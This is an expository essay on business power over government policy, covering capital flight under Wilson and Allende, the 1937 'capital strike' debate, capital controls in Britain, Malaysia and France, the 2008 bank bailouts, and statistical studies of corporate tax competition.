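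In 1964, Lord Cromer, the governor of the Bank of England, pressed Harold Wilson's government to raise interest rates, reduce demand and give up its main welfare and investment plans to satisfy the markets, according to Lobster's *Wilson and sterling in 1964*. At their stormiest meeting, on 24 November, Wilson refused to let central bankers overrule an elected government and threatened to float the pound and call an election on the issue. According to Lobster's *Harold Wilson, the Bank of England and the Cecil King ‘coup’*, Cromer feared that a fall in the pound would drive money out of London, so he arranged $3 billion of credit from other leading industrial countries.

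Wilson could resist because a collapse of sterling would also have hurt the people who were asking him to retreat. But the loan left sterling vulnerable, because foreign governments, companies and individuals held £4.5 billion in London, which they could try to convert if they lost confidence. After another run on the pound in July 1966, the government cut demand by about £500 million and froze wages. In November 1967 it devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40, after the Bank spent about £200 million defending the old rate on the last day. Two months later ministers announced they would bring back the prescription charges they had abolished in 1965.

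Wilson's government also had a clear programme and gave up parts of it under pressure from holders of sterling. But his decision to defend the exchange rate for three years left the government exposed to that pressure, and the trade deficit and military spending abroad would have strained sterling under a Conservative government as well. Cromer's role further complicates the case, because he headed the state-owned Bank of England and passed on the markets' demands together with his own opinion of Labour's plans, which made it hard for the government to tell the two apart.

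### Chile under Allende

Block based his imagined sequence partly on Chile between 1970 and 1973, so the Chilean case is not independent evidence for it. Salvador Allende won the presidency with little more than a third of the vote and a programme to nationalise copper, banking and large industrial firms. The owners of those firms had reason to stop investing because they expected to lose whatever they built. During 1971 the country's foreign reserves fell from roughly $400 million to $160 million. Private owners caused only part of that fall, and it is probably impossible to know how much.

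The United States was trying to damage Chile's economy. President Nixon had told the CIA to make it "scream", and a US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the agency had spent $8 million on covert action there between Allende's election and the coup. The committee also found that American aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and short-term US commercial credit from around $300 million under the previous president to around $30 million in 1972. Some lenders may have been following the US government's lead, but others had their own reasons, because Chile suspended payments on much of its foreign debt in November 1971.

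Allende's own policies also badly damaged the economy. The government raised wages sharply, held down prices and covered its deficit by printing money. Output grew quickly in 1971, but shortages followed, and by 1973 inflation had reached several hundred per cent a year. The price of copper, Chile's main export, also fell by almost a quarter in 1971, and any government would have lost foreign reserves under these conditions.

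Chile also does not show officials giving way to investors, because Allende kept to the main lines of his programme until the armed forces overthrew his government in September 1973. He made one large concession to business pressure, bringing military officers into the cabinet after truck owners stopped work in October 1972 and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. That stoppage was organised and had political demands, so it is an example of strategic power. The case supports the claim that a radical government can face disinvestment, conspiracy and a crisis of its own making at the same time, but it is little help in estimating what disinvestment alone would have done.

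### The disputed "capital strike" of 1937–38

American output fell by nearly 10 per cent in the recession of 1937–38 (Rafti, *Roosevelt's Recession*, 2015). Private investment fell more steeply, from about $12 billion in 1937 to $7 billion in 1938. According to a history quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Capital Strike* (2008), President Franklin Roosevelt suspected a political conspiracy, a "capital strike" meant to remove him from office and destroy the New Deal. In December 1937 two members of his administration, Robert Jackson and Harold Ickes, attacked big business in speeches. Jackson called the slump in investment a general strike.

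Henry Morgenthau, Roosevelt's treasury secretary, also believed that investors were holding back but did not think they were plotting. *Recession of 1937* explains that his contacts in finance had persuaded him that years of unbalanced budgets had made them lose confidence in the administration. The economic historian Robert Higgs takes a similar view. *An Unfriendly Climate for Business*, published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, uses Higgs's work to argue that Roosevelt's attacks on business and his plan to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court frightened investors. If so, investment fell without investors having to coordinate.

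A third explanation attributes the 1937 recession to fiscal and monetary policy rather than to a deliberate investment strike or a loss of business confidence. The government paid a large bonus to First World War veterans in 1936. In 1937 this stimulus ended, and workers and employers began paying the new social security tax. The Federal Reserve also required banks to hold more of their deposits in reserve. Customers had less to spend, so firms had less reason to expand. In the statistical models in *Roosevelt's Recession*, the association with output is two to three times as large for government spending as for the money supply. This suggests that the budget contributed more than the Federal Reserve did, but it cannot rule out that a loss of confidence also played a part.

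The recovery that began in the summer of 1938 does not show whether the government's budget or lost business confidence caused the recession, because it followed measures that addressed both. In April Roosevelt had asked Congress for about $3 billion of new spending, and in May Congress had sharply reduced the tax on undistributed profits, which business hated.

People had made the same accusation a few years earlier, while Congress was debating securities regulation. Average monthly issues of new securities fell by 93 per cent between 1929 and 1933, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. *431 Days* finds strong anecdotes but little proof of an organised strike, and attributes most of the fall to the crash and the Depression. One would expect investment to fall steeply in a depression even if every investor had supported Roosevelt.

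### Deliberate strikes in the Obama years

Kevin Young, Tarun Banerjee and Michael Schwartz (2018) revived the idea of a capital strike in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* to explain why President Barack Obama delivered less reform than promised, even while Democrats controlled Congress. They argue that scholars have paid too much attention to donations and lobbying and too little to control over investment. They accept that the disinvestment of 2008 came mostly from market forces, but argue that companies then offered to invest again in return for concessions. Once officials had seen this happen, a remark about low business confidence could be enough to win concessions.

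*The Secret to Corporate Power*, an excerpt from the book *Levers of Power* published by YES! Magazine, defines a capital strike more narrowly than the usual meaning of an investment strike. Under this definition, withheld investment becomes a strike when companies demand a change of policy and promise to invest if they get it, which makes it a form of strategic structural power. A carmaker that lays off workers because sales are weak is therefore not on strike.

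Their main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis. Despite intense public anger at the banks, Congress or the regulators left out or weakened higher capital requirements and limits on bank size. Meanwhile, companies were keeping trillions of dollars in reserve. Jacobin's *How Capital Strikes Yanked Barack Obama’s Presidency to the Right* (2020) adds that 17 per cent of workers were unemployed or underemployed in November 2010, and that the $787 billion stimulus was too small for the crisis, so the administration badly needed private investment.

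The argument that this was an investment strike is weakest on intent. A company with too few customers would hold back investment anyway, and it loses nothing by asking for a tax cut at the same time. Under the definition in *Levers of Power*, its low investment would count as a strike if it made that request and promised to invest, even if it had withheld nothing for political reasons. The trillions in cash that companies held do not settle the question, because they do not show how much companies would have invested under other policies. Jacobin also notes that the administration worked hard to accommodate business from the start. If the concessions came early and investment stayed low, weak demand seems the simpler explanation, though companies could also have been holding out for more.

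Better evidence would come from comparing companies with similar sales, only some of which had a stake in a particular reform. If those with a stake cut investment more than the others and restored it when they got their way, the case for a deliberate strike would be strong. The Dodd-Frank example cannot provide this evidence because banks were also lobbying, donating and suing regulators over the same law. It is still plausible that warnings about investment made officials more cautious.

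### The bias from studying only reversals

Mitterrand's austerity is famous because the French government changed course, as Britain's did after Liz Truss's 2022 budget. A collection of such cases makes capital flight look decisive because it leaves out governments that kept their policies despite capital flight.

To learn whether capital flight predicts which governments abandon reforms, historians need to study the governments that persisted as well as those that retreated. Suppose 40 governments attempt a major reform, 10 abandon it, and 8 of those 10 suffer capital flight. If 24 of the other 30 also suffer flight, the proportion is 80 per cent in both groups, and flight does not help to predict which governments retreat. Even the full 40 cases exclude governments that feared flight too much to attempt a reform, so the count understates the influence of capital flight.

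In May 1981 the French government lost a third of its reserves but kept to its economic program. It retreated later, when it also had a large trade deficit and little room to borrow.

### Attlee's government after 1945

Clement Attlee's Labour government in Britain made more far-reaching reforms than Wilson's and kept most of them. It nationalised the Bank of England, coal, the railways, electricity, gas and steel, founded the National Health Service, and kept the top rate of income tax above 90 per cent. Investors had as much reason to leave Britain then as they had to leave France in 1981.

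Exchange controls made capital flight difficult for most investors in Britain under Attlee's Labour government. Britain had introduced the controls in 1939, and Attlee's government made them permanent in 1947. People needed official permission to move money out of the sterling area, the group of countries that used the pound or held their reserves in it. They faced fewer restrictions on investing elsewhere within the area, such as in Australia or South Africa.

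Britain's brief relaxation of its exchange controls gives some idea of how much money they were keeping in. As a condition of a $3.75 billion loan, the United States required Britain to let foreigners convert the sterling they earned from trade into dollars from July 1947. Within about five weeks Britain had lost nearly $1 billion, and the government suspended convertibility. But many of those who converted were foreign governments and banks that needed dollars to pay for American goods, so the loss does not measure fear of nationalisation. Ministers cut imports and investment in response but left the nationalisation programme in place.

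Attlee's government had other protections besides exchange controls. Shareholders in nationalised companies received government bonds as compensation. Firms had years of postponed orders to fill and were short of steel and timber, which the government rationed, so a manager who refused to invest would have left materials to a competitor. This fits Block's view that reconstruction weakens business's veto over policy. American loans, followed by Marshall aid from 1948, paid for imports that Britain could not otherwise have afforded. Because these conditions coincided, it is impossible to say how Attlee would have fared with exchange controls alone.

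### Malaysia's capital controls of 1998

Malaysia imposed new capital controls in the middle of a crisis. When investors pulled money out of East Asia in 1997, the government first raised interest rates and announced an 18 per cent cut in its spending, as the IMF was recommending elsewhere. The economy continued to shrink. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad wanted lower interest rates, but institutions in Singapore were offering 20 to 40 per cent interest on deposits in ringgit, the Malaysian currency, so that they could sell it and bet on its fall. According to Kaplan and Rodrik's *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (2002), the gap between these rates and those in Malaysia set off massive capital flight.

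On 1 September 1998 the Malaysian government banned offshore trading in ringgit, ordered owners to bring home ringgit held abroad, and barred foreign investors from taking their investments out for a year. It then fixed the exchange rate at 3.80 ringgit to the dollar, 10 per cent above its recent level, and cut interest rates. Companies that had built factories in Malaysia could still send their profits home.

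Investors and commentators predicted disaster. The rating agency Moody's downgraded Malaysian securities, Morgan Stanley dropped the country from its international share index, and the extra interest that investors demanded on Malaysian bonds rose by more than two percentage points in September. But the exchange rate held, no black market in foreign currency appeared, and the economy recovered.

South Korea and Thailand, which had borrowed from the IMF and left their markets open, also recovered. Kaplan and Rodrik argue that a fair comparison should measure each country's recovery from the date it adopted its rescue policy, which was about a year earlier in Korea and Thailand. By this measure, Malaysia recovered faster, with smaller losses of jobs and wages and lower inflation. If the comparison starts in September 1998 for every country, the results are mixed and generally less favourable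 to Malaysia. Kaplan and Rodrik prefer the first method because Korea and Thailand had already regained some of investors' confidence by then, whereas pressure on the ringgit was at its peak. The second method is easier to justify if that pressure would soon have eased anyway.

Malaysia's short-term foreign debt was only 42 per cent of its reserves in 1996, against 103 per cent in Thailand and 284 per cent in Korea, so foreign lenders could not empty the reserves by refusing to renew their loans. The exemption for factory owners also kept the government out of conflict with the investors it needed most. The government was not redistributing wealth either. Kaplan and Rodrik cite the economist K. S. Jomo's complaint that the controls had helped to rescue businesses with friends in the regime. Malaysia is therefore good evidence that a state can halt a run on its currency, but it offers little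 evidence on whether controls could protect a government that wanted to tax or nationalise those businesses.

France had exchange controls as well, but they did not save Mitterrand's expansion. Ewenczyk and Davanne (1989), in *Mouvements de capitaux et crises de change au début des années quatre-vingt*, set out to assess how well the controls worked between 1981 and 1986, using the Bank of France's records of cross-border payments. Such controls can stop a saver from buying foreign shares, but they are less effective against a company that pays its foreign suppliers early and delays bringing home its export earnings. They also do nothing to pay for imports. Malaysia had a trade surplus in 1998 because the slump had cut its imports, and Attlee had American money to cover Britain's deficit. In 1983 France had a deficit and, if Guigou was right, could no longer borrow without conditions.

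## Comparative case studies of when business wins and loses

The reversals in France and Britain each had several causes, and a single history cannot show how much each one contributed. Comparative case studies try to rule some of them out. Researchers compare governments that faced much the same decision, or one government that faced it at different times, and look for cases where structural and instrumental power should lead to different results. Suppose two industries oppose the same tax. One lobbies hard but owns mines that cannot move, while the other has hardly any lobbyists but could move its offices within a month. If the government exempts only the second industry, fear of losing investment explains the decision better than lobbying does. Real cases are never this neat, and critics of these studies usually point to another difference between the cases.

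### American states before and after 1935

Hacker and Pierson compare American social policy before and after the federal government took over much of it. They propose that business has more structural power when investment can move easily. If so, that power should be greatest in a decentralised federation, because a company can move from Ohio to Indiana more easily than from the United States to Germany.

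State policy before the Depression fits this prediction. No state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. Six had old-age pension laws by then, but these took effect only in counties that agreed to provide pensions. Few did, and about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension. Most states did introduce compensation for accidents at work, which employers wanted because lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. Fifteen states passed minimum wages for women, but nearly all of them had little industry. In the industrial Midwest and Northeast, only Massachusetts passed such a law, and it relied on publicity to shame employers who paid too little.

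Industrial states also had better organised employers, so lobbying could explain the same pattern. Differences between sectors are more informative. Hacker and Pierson report that social legislation had a better chance when it mainly affected firms with no competitors in other states, and that legislators often exempted the sectors most exposed to interstate competition. Lobbying alone would explain this only if the exposed sectors also lobbied harder.

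The Depression then changed several things at once. Investment had already collapsed, so business had less left to withhold. The Democrats won 311 House seats in 1932, against the Republicans' 116. Policy-making also moved to Washington, where officials did not have to worry about losing firms to the next state. In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which set up national old-age insurance and a system of state unemployment insurance, both funded by payroll taxes. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, one of the few executives who supported the plan, estimated that only about 5 per cent of employers wanted anything like it. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, said that concern for business confidence still affected the timing of the proposals and was a reason for phasing in the payroll taxes over three years.

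Because business lost structural and instrumental power in the same few years, the Act's passage does not show which loss mattered more. Unemployment insurance is a closer test. The Act taxed employers in every state but cancelled most of the tax for those who paid into a state scheme, so a state could no longer give its firms an advantage by having no scheme. Only Wisconsin had started one before the Act was close to passing, but by the middle of 1937 every state had a law. We would expect this if fear of competition from other states had been holding them back. However, the tax also gave states another reason to act, since a state without a scheme would now have sent its employers' money to Washington and received nothing for its unemployed.

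### Whether business lost in 1935

In *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act*, the sociologist Domhoff denies that the Act was a defeat for business. Executives of Standard Oil of New Jersey and General Electric supported it, and so did 20 business leaders who went to the White House in May 1935, including the head of the country's largest bank. Experts from Industrial Relations Counselors, a consulting firm that John D. Rockefeller Jr. financed, did much of the drafting. The government put almost all of the firm's research staff on its payroll to study unemployment insurance, and another of the firm's experts chaired the committee on old-age insurance.

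Hacker and Pierson reply that they can hardly find one significant provision that the firm suggested. But they are mainly discussing unemployment insurance, where Domhoff agrees that the experts lost. The firm wanted a national system and contributions from workers, and the drafters gave Congress a bill with neither. Domhoff's case is stronger for old-age insurance, which tied benefits to wages and took contributions from both workers and employers, as the firm had recommended on the basis of company pension plans.

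The two sides also disagree about the Clark amendment, which would have let companies with their own pension plans opt out. Its supporters listed more than 100 employers who reportedly backed it, and Hacker and Pierson count its failure as a defeat for them. Domhoff counts its failure as a victory for the corporate moderates, because Industrial Relations Counselors had told its clients that opting out would cost them more. An actuary who consulted executives after the Act passed found that 13 of the 17 who knew the amendment's details opposed it. But Folsom, one of those executives, said he had originally supported the amendment and changed his mind, so opinions collected after the Act passed are poor evidence of what business wanted beforehand.

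Scholars also dispute the motives of the Act's business supporters. Hacker and Pierson think most of them accepted it for fear of something worse, such as the Townsend Plan, which would have paid $200 a month to everyone over 60. Domhoff objects that the plan had few local clubs outside California in late 1934, when the drafters had nearly finished their old-age proposal. But Hacker and Pierson also cite the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, who privately told a group of employers in October 1934 that executives advising the government didn't believe in unemployment insurance and were supporting it to make it as bearable as possible.

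If Domhoff is right that some of the largest firms wanted old-age insurance, its passage is weaker evidence of a fall in structural power. This dispute does not affect the evidence from the states before 1929.

### Healthy banks in Washington and London

In October 2008 the American and British governments wanted to put public money into all their large banks, including the healthy ones. If only weak banks took the money, taking it would mark a bank as weak and frighten its depositors. The healthy banks were also the most likely to repay the money at a profit to the government, which could offset losses on the others.

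Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary, called the heads of nine banks to a meeting and told them to accept a combined $125 billion. Wells Fargo's chairman objected that his bank did not need the money. Paulson warned that regulators might find the bank short of capital if it refused, and all nine signed that day. In Britain, HSBC refused to take part, and the government ended up with shares only in weak banks, mainly Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds.

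Culpepper and Reinke trace the difference to where the banks earned their money. The large American banks would depend on the American market for years to come, so they could not risk antagonising its regulators. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain. In *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US*, Culpepper concludes that HSBC's power came from its relatively low dependence on Britain rather than its importance to the British economy. The US government also received warrants, rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, so taxpayers shared in the gains when the healthy banks recovered.

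HSBC was healthy as well as international, but Wells Fargo was healthy too, so comparing them helps separate the effect of international business from that of financial health. Barclays fits less well. It needed capital more than HSBC did, and it avoided state ownership by raising money from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. A bank's outside option can therefore also include private investors willing to replace the government's money, and foreign revenue does not measure access to them.

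The American banks also did fairly well. They initially paid the government a 5 per cent dividend on its investment, whereas Goldman Sachs had agreed a few weeks earlier to pay Warren Buffett 10 per cent. Paulson was able to compel the banks to take part, but he did so on terms they could not have obtained elsewhere.

### Banks that do nothing

Culpepper and Reinke explain how one bank resisted a government. Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, asks why some governments paid a much larger share of the cost of rescuing their banks than others, and argues that banks are strongest when they do not act together. When a large bank is about to fail, the other banks could share the cost of saving it, since a general collapse would hurt them too, but each would rather leave the cost to someone else. Woll compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each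 other and the one who swerves loses. If ministers believe the banks are too disorganised to act together, the government has to give way and rescue the bank with taxpayers' money.

Danish banks had a tradition of joint action, and in October 2008 they agreed to contribute up to 35 billion kroner towards a state guarantee of deposits and other bank debts. Irish banks made no such arrangement, and the Irish government guaranteed their debts and eventually put about €64 billion into them. But Irish banks had also lent far more recklessly on property, and they could not have covered losses of that size by cooperating. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how cooperation affects who pays first than of how it affects the final cost.

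If Woll is right, counting lobbyists or measuring the strength of trade associations can misjudge an industry's power, because a well-organised industry is easier for a government to enlist. Inaction can also belong in either column of the table that separates automatic from strategic power, since some banks cannot organise and others could but pretend otherwise.

Woll also cites several studies that found lobbying less effective than its cost would suggest. One examined more than 2,000 positions taken by the US Chamber of Commerce and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Another followed nearly 100 randomly chosen issues in Washington and found almost no relationship between money and policy change, partly because there were often rich groups on both sides. These results make it less safe to assume that lobbyists are responsible when business wins, though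 they do not show that structural power is responsible instead.

### What officials expected

Fairfield's *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* judges structural power by whether officials expected a tax to reduce investment, and instrumental power by how united business was and how close it was to political parties. In the mid-2000s, companies paid 17 per cent tax on profits in Chile and 35 per cent in Argentina. Investors could leave either country, and Argentina had defaulted on its debt in 2001, so it had at least as much reason to fear that they would. But Chilean business had a strong national association and close ties to right-wing parties in Congress, while Argentine business was divided. Fairfield therefore attributes much of the difference in tax rates to instrumental power.

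Argentina's soybean farmers had little structural or instrumental power. They could not move their land, prices were high enough for them to keep planting, and they had few allies in government. Argentine presidents raised taxes on farm exports repeatedly after 2002. When another increase came in March 2008, farmers blocked roads for months, and in July the Senate rejected the increase on the vice-president's casting vote. An official who looked only at the farmers' investment decisions and lobbying would have expected the increase to survive.

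Chile's 2014 tax reform is a closer test of whether governments give way because they expect investment to fall, since President Bachelet's coalition had a majority in both houses. The government planned to raise the tax on profits from 20 to 25 per cent and to end the rule business most wanted to keep, which let owners postpone personal tax on profits they left in their companies. The final law let many companies choose a system that still taxed owners only when they withdrew profits, in return for a company rate of 27 per cent. Because the government did not need the opposition's votes, Fairfield plausibly emphasizes its fear that investment would fall. But some centrist senators in the coalition also wanted changes, and the price of copper was falling. Investment was already weakening, which made business's warnings more convincing and harder to check.

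Bell and Hindmoor, who deny that structural power works automatically, give officials' ideas even more weight. *Structural Power without the Structure* (Kalaitzake 2022) recounts their main British example, which concerns bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks warned that higher capital requirements would reduce lending. But the Bank of England came to think that better-capitalised banks would lend more, and a new committee with its own powers put that view into practice. With the press and public also sceptical of the banks, the requirements rose.

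The banks' warnings still had some force, however. In April 2015 HSBC announced that it was considering moving its headquarters out of Britain. That July the government began to cut its levy on banks' worldwide balance sheets and introduced a surcharge on their British profits. This shifted part of the burden from international banks to domestic ones, as Culpepper and Reinke's argument would predict, and HSBC decided to stay. Officials may have stopped believing that capital requirements would hurt lending but still believed that HSBC might leave.

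### The Dutch dividend tax

In October 2017 the new Dutch government promised to abolish a 15 per cent tax on dividends. Foreign shareholders bore most of the tax, and abolishing it would cost the treasury at least €1.4 billion a year. No party had proposed abolition in its election manifesto. Prime Minister Mark Rutte said it would help to keep large companies' headquarters in the Netherlands. Milan Babic and colleagues used the episode as a case study in *How Does Business Power Operate?* (2022).

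In April 2018 the government had to publish internal memos, which showed that Shell and Unilever had pressed for abolition during the coalition talks. The companies had used instrumental power to draw attention to their structural power, whereas the plan had at first looked like a simple case of officials anticipating an exit. The memos also made the plan far more unpopular. The issue was now public, and Woll cites Culpepper's earlier finding that companies defend their interests best in "quiet politics", away from public attention.

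The government kept to its plan until October, which suggests that public anger was not enough to defeat it. Unilever had announced that it would make Rotterdam its only headquarters, but British shareholders objected and the company gave up the move. Ten days later Rutte's government dropped the abolition and used much of the money for other tax relief for companies.

Unilever made London its only headquarters in 2020, and Shell announced a move there in 2021. The officials who had expected headquarters to leave were right, but each company kept most of its Dutch operations, and many other considerations influenced both moves. Officials can correctly predict that a company will leave and still overestimate how much investment will go with it.

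### How the studies measure structural power

These studies use the same term for things that they measure quite differently.

| Study | Main evidence of structural power | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker and Pierson | Exposure of local firms to competition from other states | Better organised employers in the same places |
| Culpepper and Reinke | Share of a bank's revenue earned abroad | Other outside options, such as private investors |
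| Woll | Banks' ability to stay out of a joint rescue | Differences in the size of the losses |
| Fairfield | Officials' expectation that a tax will reduce investment | Where that expectation came from |
| Bell and Hindmoor | Officials' beliefs about the value of investment and the credibility of threats | Cases in which investors leave whatever officials believe |

Woll notes that other researchers have measured structural power by the size of an industry or the mobility of its capital. Statistical studies such as Swank's depend on such measures because they require a comparable number for every country. Culpepper observes that countries with larger financial sectors had larger bank bailouts relative to their economies. But a bank's size would have been a misleading guide to whether it could refuse the British plan. Royal Bank of Scotland was among the largest banks in the world in 2008,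 and it had no choice but to accept.

In *Not by Structure Alone* (2015), the political scientist Kevin Young (not the historian of the same name who co-wrote *Levers of Power*) suggests a way to avoid this confusion. He separates an industry's structural prominence, which is its importance in the economy, from its power over policy. A researcher can then measure prominence first and ask whether it led to influence. A researcher who inferred a bank's power from its size could not have noticed that Royal Bank of Scotland, though prominent, was unable to refuse the British government's bailout.

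Officials' beliefs bear directly on their decisions, but researchers usually learn about those beliefs from the officials themselves after the event, and an official who has given way to business may prefer to say that there was no economic alternative. If an industry could easily leave and officials wrote at the time that they expected it to, the two facts together are much better evidence of structural power than either alone.

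### Limits and choices

Kalaitzake objects that the newer studies explain the wrong thing. He distinguishes *limits*, which reduce all possible policies to a few feasible ones, from *selections*, which are governments' choices among those few. Comparisons between countries explain selections well. But even a theory that correctly predicted the fate of every proposal to regulate banks would explain almost nothing about why other proposals never reached the agenda. Lindblom had made a similar point when he argued that business leaders feel besieged because they are always fighting over marginal issues, having won the main ones long ago.

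The bank bailouts are Kalaitzake's main example. Culpepper and Reinke, like Woll, explain why the terms differed, but nearly every affected government rescued its banks, often against public opinion, and nearly all protected the banks' creditors from losses. Later financial reforms were also weaker than their supporters had wanted in one country after another. Kalaitzake thinks these similarities are the more important puzzle and explains them by a feedback loop. Governments that depend on finance reassure investors with policies such as balanced-budget rules and low inflation targets. Those policies reduce the danger of capital flight and help preserve the economy's dependence on finance, so the next government faces the same pressure.

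He also argues that officials' ideas sometimes make no difference. Between 2010 and 2012 the Greek government adopted severe austerity, but investors still demanded very high returns to lend to it because they feared that austerity would make default more likely. This is good evidence against the view that officials' ideas always affect whether capital leaves. It less clearly shows that investors controlled policy. If no concession would bring them back, their flight gave the government no reason to prefer one policy to another, and the conditions attached to its official loans mattered more.

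It is also hard to explain why governments rescued their banks without comparing them with one that did not, because every government that did so had depositors and voters to protect as well as investors to satisfy. Iceland was an exception. In October 2008 it let its three largest banks fail, protected domestic deposits and left foreign bondholders with heavy losses. It then needed capital controls, which lasted until 2017. Its case shows that a government could make creditors bear losses, but not that others could have done so as easily, because Iceland's banks had grown too large for the state to rescue.

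If the cases are far enough apart, comparison can show the limits on which policies governments consider, as well as which ones they choose. Hacker and Pierson compare periods between which the agenda changed. Compulsory insurance was out of the question in most states in 1925 and became law ten years later. Kalaitzake's objection therefore applies better to the studies of bank bailouts than to theirs. He accepts that governments restrained finance more tightly in earlier periods, so a researcher could also compare those periods with the present.

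The newer writers reply that governments also have structural power over business. Culpepper points out that the largest banks in the American market make most of their money there, so they and the American state depend on each other. Kalaitzake could answer that a government may be able to coerce any one bank but still need banks as a group. But banks as a group also need governments, and in 2008 most of them would have failed without public guarantees or loans from central banks. This mutual dependence need not be equal, so the balance has to be judged from the evidence in each case. It also implies that a government with a large market has more room to act than one with a small market.

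For decades Swiss banking secrecy limited what other countries could tax, because their residents could hide money in Switzerland and Swiss law forbade banks to identify them. In 2009 American prosecutors threatened UBS, the largest Swiss bank, with criminal charges that could have ended its business in the United States. UBS paid $780 million and, with the Swiss authorities' consent, handed over the names of some of its American clients. Over the following years Switzerland agreed to exchange information about accounts with many other countries, most of which could never have made such a threat on their own.

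## Statistical studies of tax competition and regulation

Statistical studies cover far more governments than case studies, so one unusual country affects the results less. To run them, researchers have to break the structural argument into relationships they can measure: whether governments cut taxes when investment falls, whether they cut taxes when other governments do, and whether investment responds to the cuts. One of these can be true without the others. For example, governments might compete fiercely on taxes even if tax rates have little effect on where companies build factories.

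### Tax cuts after low investment

Swank found that in 16 democracies between 1965 and 1984, companies' tax burdens tended to be lower when business investment was low, especially in economic crises. In crises, low investment was also associated with cuts in personal income tax. The response was fairly small, however, and varied with the political context, so Swank concluded that governments have choices. Some may have cut company taxes as part of a wider set of policies that also served their core supporters.

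This design can't show why low investment and lower taxes tended to occur together. Governments often cut taxes in a recession to get people spending again, and a recession also reduces investment. The cuts in personal income tax fit that explanation at least as well as they fit governments' fear of investors.

A small response also does not mean that structural power was small. Swank could measure only how governments reacted to falls in investment that had already happened, not what they did to avoid falls they anticipated. Many of the 16 countries restricted capital movements for much of the period, so their governments had less reason to worry about capital flight than later governments did.

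### Falling rates and steady revenue

Corporate tax rates have fallen a long way since then. The Tax Foundation, an American research group that generally favours lower taxes, puts the world average at 40.18 per cent in 1980 and 23.58 per cent in 2025. *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, covers a different set of jurisdictions. Its average falls from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.5 per cent in 2019, and is 21.2 per cent in both 2020 and 2026.

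Although corporate tax rates fell, corporate tax supplied 17.3 per cent of tax revenue in the average jurisdiction in 2023, up from 12.3 per cent in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue*. Most of the increase came from poorer countries. In low-income jurisdictions, corporate tax revenue rose from 0.8 to 3.1 per cent of GDP, close to the 3.6 per cent collected in high-income ones.

When the corporate tax rate falls from 28 to 21.2 per cent, taxable profit has to grow by about a third to bring in the same revenue. The OECD's *Tax policy reforms* lists other influences on revenue, including how much profit is taxable, how many businesses are incorporated, and how well poorer countries collect what firms owe. Profits have also grown faster than wages in many countries, and governments that cut their rates often removed deductions at the same time.

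Steady revenue is therefore weak evidence that competition had no effect. If profits grew while the rate fell, owners kept a larger share of a larger sum. If governments removed deductions, they shifted the tax from companies with very high profits to companies that invest heavily. A low rate with few deductions makes sense for a government that wants to attract unusually profitable companies, or profits that a company could report in any of several countries. Przeworski and Wallerstein's model implies the opposite policy, a high rate with a full deduction for investment.

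In 2025 five jurisdictions raised their standard rates and three cut theirs or continued earlier cuts. Estonia went from 20 to 22 per cent, and a temporary surcharge took France's rate on its largest companies from 25 to about 36 per cent. Germany passed a law that will lower its national rate from 15 to 10 per cent between 2028 and 2032. Poland raised its rate for commercial banks from 19 to 30 per cent for 2026, with partial reductions to follow. A bank that lends to Polish households can't easily do so from another country, so if the structural argument is right, banks should be a safer target than exporters. Banks are also unpopular, which may have mattered just as much.

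Headline corporate tax rates fell before 2020, as the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests, but the average stopped falling while it was still far above zero. Governments now offer more of their concessions through special deductions and credits, particularly for research and for industries they consider strategic. Subsidies are also rising, and the OECD (2026) found that in 15 industrial sectors they had reached their highest level relative to revenue since the financial crisis.

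### Whether governments follow each other

Tax rates can fall in many countries at once even if no government reacts to another, because finance ministries may have adopted the same economic ideas or faced the same recession. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano tried to separate governments' reactions to each other from such shared causes in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), using data on 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. They estimated that when the average rate in other countries fell by one percentage point, a country cut its own rate by about 0.7 of a point.

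Reactions to other countries' tax rates are difficult to measure because Belgium may react to the Netherlands while the Netherlands reacts to Belgium. Devereux and his colleagues therefore replaced other countries' actual rates with rates predicted from those countries' own circumstances. They found reactions only among countries without significant capital controls, and attributed almost all of the fall in rates to the removal of controls.

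That is good evidence for competition over mobile capital, because economic ideas can cross borders whether or not money can. It isn't conclusive, because governments that came to favour free markets were likely both to remove capital controls and to cut company taxes. Michael Overesch and Johannes Rincke (2011) used later data on European countries and also found a large effect. They estimated that the average company tax rate in western Europe would have been about 12.5 percentage points higher in 2006 without tax competition.

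The usual method can detect tax competition where there is none. Teemu Lyytikäinen (2012) studied a reform in Finland that raised the lowest property tax rate a municipality could charge. The reform forced some municipalities to increase their rates, so any response from their neighbours would have been a genuine reaction. Lyytikäinen found none, although the usual method suggested a clear reaction in the same data. Buildings can't move, so this is weak evidence about how governments tax mobile companies. Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson (2017) studied taxes on capital in the American states and found that, once they allowed for shared shocks and slow responses, a state tended to move its taxes in the opposite direction to its competitors, possibly because a state that loses business to its neighbours needs a higher rate to pay for the same services.

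### How voters respond to a rival's lower rate

Governments may also follow their rivals because voters want them to. Ashok and Gaikwad (2021), in *Rivalry and Equity Considerations in Mass Support for Corporate Income Tax Policy*, collected past opinion polls and found that at least 70 per cent of American adults had supported higher taxes on companies since the late 1980s, although the federal government cut the rate sharply in that period. They ran two survey experiments on national samples to find out why policy and opinion had diverged.

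In one survey experiment, 63 per cent of respondents who received no extra information wanted higher corporate taxes. Support was 12 percentage points higher among people who had first compared the shares of federal revenue that companies and individuals pay with the shares they considered ideal. A general description of tax competition and its effect on jobs made hardly any difference.

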